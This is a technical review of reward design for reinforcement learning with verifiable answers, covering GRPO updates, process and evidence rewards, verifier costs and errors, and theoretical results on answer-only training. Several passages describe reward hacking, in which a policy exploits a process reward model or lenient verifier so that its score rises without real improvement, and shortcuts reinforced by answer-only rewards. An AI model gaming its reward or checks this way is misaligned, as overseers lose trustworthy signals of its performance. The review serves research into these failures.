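# Rewarding the answer or the reasoning: reward design for reinforcement learning with verifiable answers

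## How answer rewards and process rewards train a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question many times, the program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method best, since a computer can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek used RLVR on a model called R1-Zero, without first training it on worked solutions, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

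The reward for R1-Zero depended on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the reasoning. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so other researchers also score the reasoning steps or the sources the answer relies on. The extra scoring takes money and computing time, and it can be wrong in ways that a comparison with an answer key cannot.

### A question and four attempts

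A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the text so far the state, the next token the action and the finished response the trajectory. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a response more or less likely by changing those probabilities.

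A *rollout* is one complete response to a question, including the reasoning and the answer. The model samples its responses randomly, so the same question can produce different rollouts. A *verifier* is the program or model that checks a rollout and returns a score.

Suppose the model receives a library's annual report in eight numbered paragraphs and has to work out how many books the library held at the end of the year. Paragraph 3 gives the opening stock, 1,200 books. Paragraph 7 records 300 books bought and 100 withdrawn, so the right answer is 1,400. Paragraph 5 mentions an old plan to enlarge the collection by 200. Four rollouts come back:

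- A takes the figures from paragraphs 3 and 7 and arrives at 1,400.
- B adds the planned 200 from paragraph 5 to the opening stock and also arrives at 1,400.
- C finds paragraphs 3 and 7 but adds the withdrawn books instead of subtracting them, which gives 1,600.
- D copies the number of library members, 900, from paragraph 2.

Rollout B is a *lucky answer*: a correct final answer reached by unsound or ungrounded reasoning.

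### One GRPO update

Most of the work on these rewards uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard method before it, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response is likely to score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same question.

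To begin an update, a frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_G$ for each question $x$. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1-Zero. The verifier then gives each rollout $y_i$ a score $r_i$. If it checks only the final answer, the four library rollouts score 1, 1, 0 and 0.

GRPO next turns each score into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than its group. It subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

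$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a word that is essential to the argument is weighted the same as "therefore".

The last stage changes the policy itself. For token $t$ of rollout $i$, write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the token's probability under the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Write $\tilde{\rho}_{i,t}$ for the clipped ratio, which is the same number held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The token then contributes the smaller of two products:

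$$u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \tilde{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

Let $U_i$ be the average of $u_{i,t}$ over all the tokens of rollout $i$. GRPO adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions and sampled groups. The first part raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The clip limits how far a single batch can take this. Take a token in rollout A with an old probability of 0.10, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. The objective gains from raising that probability to 0.12 and gains nothing beyond. In rollout C, a token with the same starting point attracts no further downward push below 0.08. Settings differ a good deal: for the first reinforcement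 learning stage of the later R1 model, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts.

The second part is a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this round of training. GRPO estimates the drift at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

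which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. The penalty also limits how far a policy can go in exploiting a flawed score, as Shen and colleagues note. DeepSeek gave it a weight $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero, whose reference model it replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops the penalty altogether. After the update the cycle starts again with fresh rollouts.

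### Three ways to score a rollout

An *answer-only reward*, which many papers call an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores the reasoning steps that lead to the answer. The same book defines it as a sum of scores $r_t$, one for each step, where each score may depend on all the steps so far. An *evidence reward* is a process reward that scores only whether the answer is based on the right source, such as a document, a table cell or a region of an image.

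For the library question, a process checker might check for five steps: find the opening stock, find the purchases, find the withdrawals, set up the sum, and compute the total. It could mark each step as sound or unsound, count a step as unsound if it builds on an unsound one, and report the share of sound steps. A would then get 5 out of 5. B would get 1 out of 5, because every step after the opening stock depends on the plan. C would get 3 out of 5, and D would get 0.

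The evidence score can follow Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, who trained models on documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Their policy lists the passages it will use before it answers, and a program compares the list with an annotated one. If $P$ is the share of listed passages that are relevant and $R$ is the share of relevant passages that made the list, the score is

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R},$$

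an average that gives more weight to $R$. For the library question the annotated passages are paragraphs 3 and 7.

| Rollout | Final answer | Answer score | Process score | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right paragraphs, right sum | 1,400 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: uses the plan, right by luck | 1,400 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C: right paragraphs, wrong sum | 1,600 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| D: copies an unrelated figure | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

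The three columns rank the rollouts differently. C has perfect evidence but a wrong answer, so a reward based on evidence alone would score it the same as A. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making most of the evidence reward depend on the answer score. Their total reward is the answer score, plus $0.1F_2$, plus $0.9F_2$ times the answer score. This gives 2 for A, 1.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D.

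They also explain that they did not use $R$ alone because a policy could then earn full marks by listing every passage. $F_2$ discourages this but does not prevent it in a short document. Listing all eight paragraphs of the library report would score 0.625, more than B scored by choosing among them. In a report of a hundred paragraphs, listing them all would score about 0.09.

### Telling a sound solution from a lucky one

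With the answer-only reward, A and B both have an advantage of +1, so the update makes both A's correct reading of the report and B's habit of picking up a convenient number more likely. Gupta and Joshi call such a case a false positive of the verifier if the designer wanted valid reasoning. If the designer wanted only correct answers, the verifier made no error. *SEVA* (2026), which covers a system that checks whether sources support a claim, objects that a right-or-wrong reward gives credit for lucky guesses.

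A *composite reward*, a single signal built from several scores, can separate the two. Add half of the process score to the answer score:

| Rollout | Answer score | Half the process score | Total | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 | +1.29 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +1 | +0.62 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.21 |

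The mean total is 0.725 and the standard deviation about 0.60. A now gets roughly twice the push of B, and C, which went wrong late, loses less than D. But B's advantage is still positive, so training continues to reinforce the lucky route, only more weakly. For these four rollouts the process score would need a weight above 2 before B's advantage turned negative. Above 2.5, C would outrank B despite its wrong answer, and above about 3.3 training would reinforce C outright. A designer who wants to punish luck has to accept some reward for failure. (The example adds the scores first and normalises the total; normalising each score separately gives different advantages.)

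A single total per rollout still applies equally to all its tokens. *DeepSeekMath* describes a finer method, in which GRPO normalises the step scores over all steps in the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. In the library example, with process scores alone, a sound step has a normalised score of about +1.11 and an unsound one about −0.90. The tokens of B's first step, which was sound, receive −2.51 because four unsound steps follow. The tokens of C's first step receive +1.51 and those of its fourth step, where the sum went wrong, receive −1.81, so the update can strengthen the start of a failed solution and weaken its end.

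Whether GRPO needs this help is disputed. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) argues that the standard algorithm implicitly carries step-level rewards, and questions the need to change its objective. A simple case makes the idea plausible. If A and C began with the same sentences, A's +1 and C's −1 would largely cancel over the shared text, so the net update would come mainly from where they diverge. This requires the group to contain rollouts that share an opening but end differently, and it does not help separate A from B.

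### Groups that give no signal

Suppose all four rollouts had given the wrong total. Every score is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and each advantage is formally 0/0. Software either adds a tiny constant to the denominator or skips the group, which makes every advantage zero. Four right answers have the same effect. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that the policy still changes, because the drift penalty pulls it towards the reference model. The policy may even get worse on such a question.

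Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how the signal depends on the split. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, then (leaving aside the clip and the penalty) the GRPO update for that question is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the right rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight it is 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 when a single answer is right, and 0 when all agree.

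If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, its $G$ answers are all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. In a group of eight, this probability is 0.8% for a question the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of the model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal in groups of eight, and 17% would still give none in groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so no group size would help with that 11.2%.

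Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that estimating the share of unanimous groups from the average success rate always gives too low a figure when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Its average is 50%, which suggests that 12.5% of groups of four answers will be unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, but the true share is 66%. In their training logs for a nine-billion-parameter model on school word problems, the share was 69%.

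If the only goal is correct answers, a question whose sampled answers are all right matters less than one whose sampled answers are all wrong, because the policy has already mastered it. Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got no reward at all on 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. After one pass of GRPO training, the share was 39.9%. On a harder set, it fell from 82.9% to 78.2%.

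A process score breaks the tie. Suppose the four wrong rollouts have process scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, again with a weight of one half. The totals are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The weight doesn't affect these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. So when every rollout in a group gets the same answer reward, the process score alone directs the update, however little weight the designer gave it. A good process score helps most in these groups, but the answer reward can't counteract a bad one.

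Other methods address the missing training signal without a process score. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples replacements, which required 3.5 times as many samples in a simulation by Bay and Yearick. Nie and colleagues stop comparing with the group mean and give every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. With groups of four, this raised accuracy on school word problems to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a GRPO variant that kept the comparison. None of these methods can distinguish a right answer reached by sound reasoning from one reached by luck.

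### Who supplies the score, and what it costs

The verifier has to score every rollout. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, or about 5.3 million responses, some tens of thousands of tokens long. An exact-match check takes almost no computing power, even at this volume. For code, DeepSeek's verifier ran each program against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that the model being trained ends up exploiting them when training is done at scale, and that retraining them takes considerable computing power.

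Automatic checks make mistakes too, and each kind errs mostly in one direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability question with the answer 448/15625, for which a rule-based checker rejected the equal decimal 0.028672. Across 500 problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as the checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including a response that ended in a row of empty answer boxes. Tests for code tend to err by accepting faulty programs, which can pass when the tests cover too few cases.

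Mixed systems increase training time moderately. One that Gupta and Joshi review calls a small model only when the rule-based check rejects an answer, which adds 6% to the time of a training step. Another added 25.7% to training time. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found model-based verifiers more accurate than rules on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training, so accuracy measured beforehand is a poor guide to choosing a verifier.

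Process rewards usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a model trained to score individual steps. The first difficulty is obtaining the labels to train it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), one of the early comparisons of answer and process feedback, released about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions. Human labels are expensive, and annotators find it hard to agree, according to *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025). The common automatic alternative is to have a model complete the solution several times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that one such dataset took about 260 hours on four A100 graphics processors, which its creators considered a small amount of computation. But as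 *SCAN* (2025) points out, the resulting label estimates the completing model's chance of success from that step, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from an error and a weak one may fail after a correct step.

A general language model can also judge the steps directly. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and then answer, checked 50 of its judge's annotated rollouts by hand and agreed with 84% of the step labels. It also compared the judge's labels with those of a frontier model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 on answer steps, 0.52 on search steps and only 0.12 on steps of pure reasoning. The reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, so their figure is rough, but they are the kind of step that a process reward for mathematics would score.

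Using a judge need not make training prohibitively slow. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a training step on simulated household tasks, run on shared machines, took 340 to 420 seconds with a language-model annotator and 270 to 400 without. Generating the rollouts took about three quarters of the step time. The method annotated only failed attempts, so calls to the annotator fell from about 116 per step to 14 as the policy improved.

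Evidence rewards shift most of the work to data preparation. Once the relevant passages are marked, scoring only requires comparing two lists. For their 46,000 questions, Chen and colleagues had one large language model write the questions, mark the evidence and grade the results, and they kept only pairs rated above 9 out of 10. This is affordable, but a model that grades its own annotations may miss its own mistakes. Evidence in images is harder to list, so *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks it either by keywords or with a second model that looks at the picture.

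### Hacking and transfer

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the intended performance stays flat or falls. Agrawal and colleagues saw it when they replaced the answer check with a PRM as the reward. On hard questions, the PRM's scores climbed quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed. They could see this because they still used the answer check to measure performance. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that without a second measure, a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or exploiting the verifier. An answer-only reward for mathematics comes with a fairly good measure of intended performance, but a reward for reasoning seldom does, because designers who had a reliable measure of sound reasoning would train on it.

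A policy can also make real improvements that are limited to the kind of questions it trained on. *In-distribution* performance is measured on data of the same kind as the training questions, and *cross-dataset transfer* is performance on datasets or task types that training did not use. *DeepSeekMath* took its training questions from two collections, GSM8K and MATH. It counted the tests from those two as in-domain and all other benchmarks as out-of-domain. The trained model improved on both kinds, but the out-of-domain tests were still mathematics. A fair test of transfer for the library model would use a hospital's accounts, or a table in place of numbered paragraphs. Lucky routes to the right answer should fail there, because an old plan will seldom match the year's true figures twice. This is the main reason to expect a reward for sound steps or correct evidence to transfer better than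 a reward for answers.

That expectation needs testing against the simpler alternative of checking only the answer and using larger groups or better-chosen questions. The evidence needs to show when scoring steps or sources improves a model enough, on both new and familiar data, to justify the labels and computing it requires and the new ways it gives the model to game the reward.

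## Mathematical results on what answer-only rewards can teach

An answer-only reward gives a whole solution a single score. Training might therefore take many more attempts to identify which steps led to that score, or it might reinforce flawed reasoning that still reaches right answers. Since 2025 theorists have proved results on both possibilities, mostly for learners much simpler than a language model.

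### How much data an answer-only learner needs

These results count the complete attempts, or trajectories, that a learner must see before its policy's average reward comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This count could grow exponentially with the number of steps in an attempt, called the *horizon*, $H$, because $H$ steps with two options each allow $2^H$ different attempts, and each final score applies to only one of them.

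Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the growth is only polynomial if the data are suitable. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ attempts, each with its total reward. It searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions that assign a reward to every step, and picks the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any method designed for step feedback. The fitted rewards misjudge a policy's average reward by at most about

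$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails and $C$ measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. For a fixed error and fixed coverage, $n$ grows as $H^3$, so solutions twice as long need eight times the data.

$C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the policy takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state. Suppose an attempt consists of ten two-way choices, the data come from coin flips, and the policy always goes left. Each left turn is twice as common under the policy as in the data, so $C$ is 2. The same ratio for whole attempts is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, but the theorem uses only the smaller number.

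This is surprising, because an early error in the fitted step rewards could cancel a later one, leaving the total right even when the individual rewards are badly wrong. The proof rules that out for states that many attempts pass through. If attempts reach a state by different openings and leave it by different endings, the errors can cancel in every combination only if every opening has nearly the same error.

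In text generation, by contrast, the state is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for models that generate token by token, coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole attempts. The equivalence still holds formally, because methods that use step rewards depend on the same coverage. But the ratio is 1,024 for ten choices and far larger for a real solution, so the guarantee is very weak under either kind of feedback.

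More importantly for reward design, the theorem also assumes that the step rewards add up to the final score, so both kinds of feedback describe the same goal. The process score for the library question describes a different goal, since rollout B earned full marks for its answer but a fifth of the marks for its steps. If B's route always gave the right total, a learner could not discover from any number of answer scores that the route was unsound. The theorem is about how efficiently a learner can pursue right answers, so someone who wants sound reasoning for its own sake can accept the theorem and still pay for step labels.

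Jia and colleagues also examine automatic step labels that record how often a completing model succeeds from each step. They prove that adding up these success rates can favour the wrong policy, while adding up the *changes* in success rate cannot, provided the estimates are accurate. In a two-step example, the completing model succeeds half the time from the start. After opening *a*, every continuation succeeds 70% of the time. After opening *b*, the model succeeds only 30% of the time, because it usually misses the one continuation that always works.

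| Opening, then best continuation | Success rate after step 1 | Success rate after step 2 | Sum of rates | Sum of changes from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| *b* | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on the sum of rates would choose *a* and succeed 70% of the time, although *b* followed by the right continuation always succeeds. The changes in rate add up to the final rate minus the starting rate, because the intermediate rates cancel. The same cancellation occurs in potential-based shaping, an older technique for adding step rewards without changing which policy is best.

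### When the policy collects its own data

GRPO samples new rollouts from the latest policy instead of learning from a fixed dataset, which theorists call online learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that answer-only rewards and step rewards are nearly equivalent in this case too. Its algorithm needs a number of attempts proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, about $H$ times as many as a comparable method that uses step rewards. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the *coverability*, is the coverage ratio of the best possible dataset against every policy the learner might try.

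The algorithm looks for one function for step rewards and another for future success that together fit the attempts so far and predict as much reward as possible. It then tries the resulting policy. Fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck in a region where further attempts give it no new information. A simpler algorithm works when each action has only one possible result. Language models meet that condition, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. They may not meet the coverability condition. If a policy could learn to produce any sequence of 20 two-way choices, no dataset could bring the ratio below $2^{20}$, about a million.

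Without good coverage, the equivalence can fail. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. A learner needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if it receives the reward for each step, but exponentially many in $d$ if it receives only the sum, even when it is given the exact effect of each action on the state. There are too many actions to try them all, so the learner must infer the value of some actions from others. The separate step rewards have a structure that makes this inference easy, but summing them destroys that structure. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, since a two-step problem can need far more attempts than a longer one.

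*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives the most exact result on how much more fixed data answer-only learning needs than learning from step feedback. With step rewards between 0 and 1, and totals therefore between 0 and the horizon $H$, answer-only learning takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts when coverage is good. Ren and Xie prove that one algorithm achieves this and that none can do better. The known minimum for step feedback is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they conclude that seeing only the total increases the number of attempts needed by a factor of $H$.

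Apart from the missing step rewards, their hardest case is almost trivial. It is a fixed chain with one state per step and two actions in each state. The difficulty comes from noise in the recorded total, which can be wrong by as much as $H$. With $n$ attempts, the learner can judge each step only to within about $H/\sqrt{n}$. Over $H$ steps the losses add up to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n = H^4/\varepsilon^2$. An exact-match check for mathematics has hardly any such noise, since the same rollout always gets the same score, so the extra factor may overstate the number of attempts needed there. The factor fits better where a language model grades the answers and its scores vary.

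All these polynomial results concern rewards that are summed over steps. In a mathematical derivation, one wrong step usually ruins the answer, so the final score is closer to a product, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that under this rule a learner with fixed data may need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps, even when the coverage ratio is at most 2 and the effect of every action is known. For 20 steps, their bound is more than 262,000 attempts to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth. The problem resembles opening a combination lock with 20 two-way switches when the only feedback is whether the door opens. If each correct switch clicked, the lock could be opened quickly without searching through combinations.

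A trained language model does not set its switches at random, though. If it gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.9, whole solutions succeed 12% of the time, and with probability 0.5 they succeed about once in a million. At the 12% rate, a group of 16 rollouts will usually contain a correct solution for GRPO to reinforce. Because the step probabilities multiply, answer-only training depends heavily on how good the policy is at the start, or on how easy its first questions are.

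### Which reasoning gets the credit

Once a model gets some answers right, rewarding them under GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, given one condition. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

Let a share $p$ of the rollouts for a question contain sound reasoning, which they define as logically accurate and complete. Sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$. With an answer-only reward, the mean score in a large group is

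$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta,$$

and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. A sound rollout scores $\alpha$ on average, so its average advantage is $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$. Substituting for $\mu$, and doing the same for unsound rollouts, gives

$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If a question gets both kinds of rollout, everything except $\alpha-\beta$ is positive, so sound reasoning gains on average exactly when $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The large group matters only for the sizes of the two advantages. A small group doesn't change their signs, because a rollout's advantage depends on its reasoning only through whether its answer is right.

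With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, 30 of 100 rollouts are sound, and 27 of those are right. Of the 70 unsound rollouts, 14 are right by luck. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the average advantage is +1.00 for sound rollouts and −0.43 for unsound ones. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, even though it starts in the minority and the reward depends only on the answer. The 14 lucky rollouts still receive +1.20 each, the same as the 27 sound rollouts that were right. Unsound reasoning has a negative average advantage only because the other 56 unsound rollouts receive −0.83 each.

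Now suppose that nearly every library in the training data bought exactly what it had planned to, so that B's shortcut of adding the planned purchases gives the right total 95% of the time. If all the unsound rollouts use this shortcut, $\beta$ is 0.95, the mean reward is 0.935 and the standard deviation is 0.25. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of −0.14, and the shortcut has +0.06. Training eliminates careful reading of the report, though slowly at first because both methods usually succeed.

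A complete reversal should be rare under the strict definition of soundness. Accurate and complete reasoning seldom gives a wrong answer, so $\alpha$ is well below 1 mainly when the verifier rejects right answers. Accepting wrong answers raises $\beta$, and both kinds of error narrow the gap that the theorem depends on.

The average hides a more common problem. With $\beta = 0.2$ again, the 70 unsound rollouts could consist of 10 that use the shortcut and are right 95% of the time, and 60 that guess and are right 7.5% of the time. The mean is still 0.41, the condition still holds, and sound reasoning still has an average advantage of +1.00. But the shortcut's average advantage is $(0.95-0.41)/0.49$, or +1.10, so it grows faster than sound reasoning even as unsound reasoning as a whole declines. GRPO reinforces any habit whose success rate is above the group's average, and the theorem does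 not prevent it from reinforcing a successful shortcut when bad guesses lower the average for unsound reasoning.

The algebra also applies to properties other than logical soundness. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" and use the same result to argue that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training because long responses were right more often. They acknowledge that a model may start with biases that happen to give right answers, and that GRPO could then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

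They looked for the predicted effect in a 32-billion-parameter model before and after answer-only training, using an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each solution several times. When only the final answer counted, the untrained model caught up with the trained one once both had enough attempts at each problem. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024. In their own training run, the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses. This is expected with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward.

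### The step scores already inside GRPO

The α and β theorem treats each rollout as a single unit that is either sound or unsound. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller) analyzes the parts of a rollout. It proves that answer-only GRPO is mathematically identical to a method with step scores whenever rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens.

Arrange the group as a tree that branches wherever two rollouts diverge. Each stretch of shared text belongs to a set $S$ of rollouts, and its implicit score is the average answer reward of that set. For any token in the stretch, all the rollouts in $S$ have the same text so far, so changing the token's probability has the same effect in each. Their separate advantages therefore combine into one:

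$$\sum_{i \in S} A_i = |S| \cdot \frac{\bar{r}_S - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}_S$ is the average reward in $S$ and $|S|$ the number of rollouts in it. The fraction is the advantage that a step score of $\bar{r}_S$ would produce. The proof assumes one update per batch, so that the clip never acts, and gives every token in the group equal weight, as DAPO does, where the original GRPO first averages over each rollout.

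Sullivan and Koller measured how often responses began the same way while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no shared opening, and all 1,100 groups of 36 had some. Overlap increased during training as the model's responses became more alike. A single shared first word is enough to count, so these figures show that implicit step scores are nearly always present, but they don't show that the scores cover much of the reasoning.

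The implicit scores also contain no new information, because the identity only rearranges a sum of answer rewards. Each score estimates how often an opening leads to a right answer, sometimes from only two rollouts. If three rollouts open with the library's old plan and all reach 1,400 by luck, that opening gets a high score, even though an explicit checker that compared the plan with paragraph 7 would give it a low one. The result therefore weakens the case for step labels made from completion success rates, which GRPO already partly estimates as a by-product of training, but not the case for checking whether the reasoning is sound.

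Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $|S|$, which multiplies the update to an opening by the number of rollouts that share it. The policy concentrates on an opening that did better than average and stops exploring others, and it may abandon a below-average opening that leads to the best solution. In their example, six rollouts score 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share their first three tokens. The shared opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so its advantage is about −0.2, counted three times, although it leads to the only full score in the group.

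The proposed correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it at that point. The opening in the example still has an advantage of −0.2, but it counts only once. According to the paper, this fully fixes the loss of exploration but only reduces the tendency to abandon good openings. The original weighting is arguably not a flaw, because an opening that the policy uses often does contribute more to its average reward. λ-GRPO follows the average reward less closely in order to gain variety.

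The test results favour the correction but are not conclusive. On an artificial task, the model had to find the best of 16 paths, where paths that began the same way carried a penalty. In one setting it found the best path 75% of the time with λ-GRPO and never with GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO without a drift penalty, and 57.4% and 53.9% with one. A smaller Llama model scored 1.6 points higher with λ-GRPO than with GRPO without the penalty, and 0.2 points lower with it. The training questions all came from one dataset, and some benchmarks are so small that the margin of error on a single score was about nine points. Still, λ-GRPO reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps as GRPO on average, with almost no extra computation.

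### Why easy questions matter

All these mechanisms depend on the model getting some answers right. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a small transformer (the type of network behind language models), easy questions can supply those right answers, and that without any easy questions the model learns essentially nothing.

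The task gives the model two separate chains of $n$ points each, presented as a shuffled list of links, and a starting point on one chain. The model earns a reward of 1 for naming the last point of that chain. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such problem in one step, so the model must write out intermediate points. It can do this efficiently, by following the links forward, or wastefully, by moving back and forth until it happens to reach the end. Both methods can earn nearly the full reward because it depends only on the final answer.

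What the model learns next depends on how far from the end the training questions start. If a fixed share $c$ of them start within a few links of the end, then after a training time proportional to $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$ each step goes forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds from any starting point, including ones farther from the end than any in training. But if every question starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

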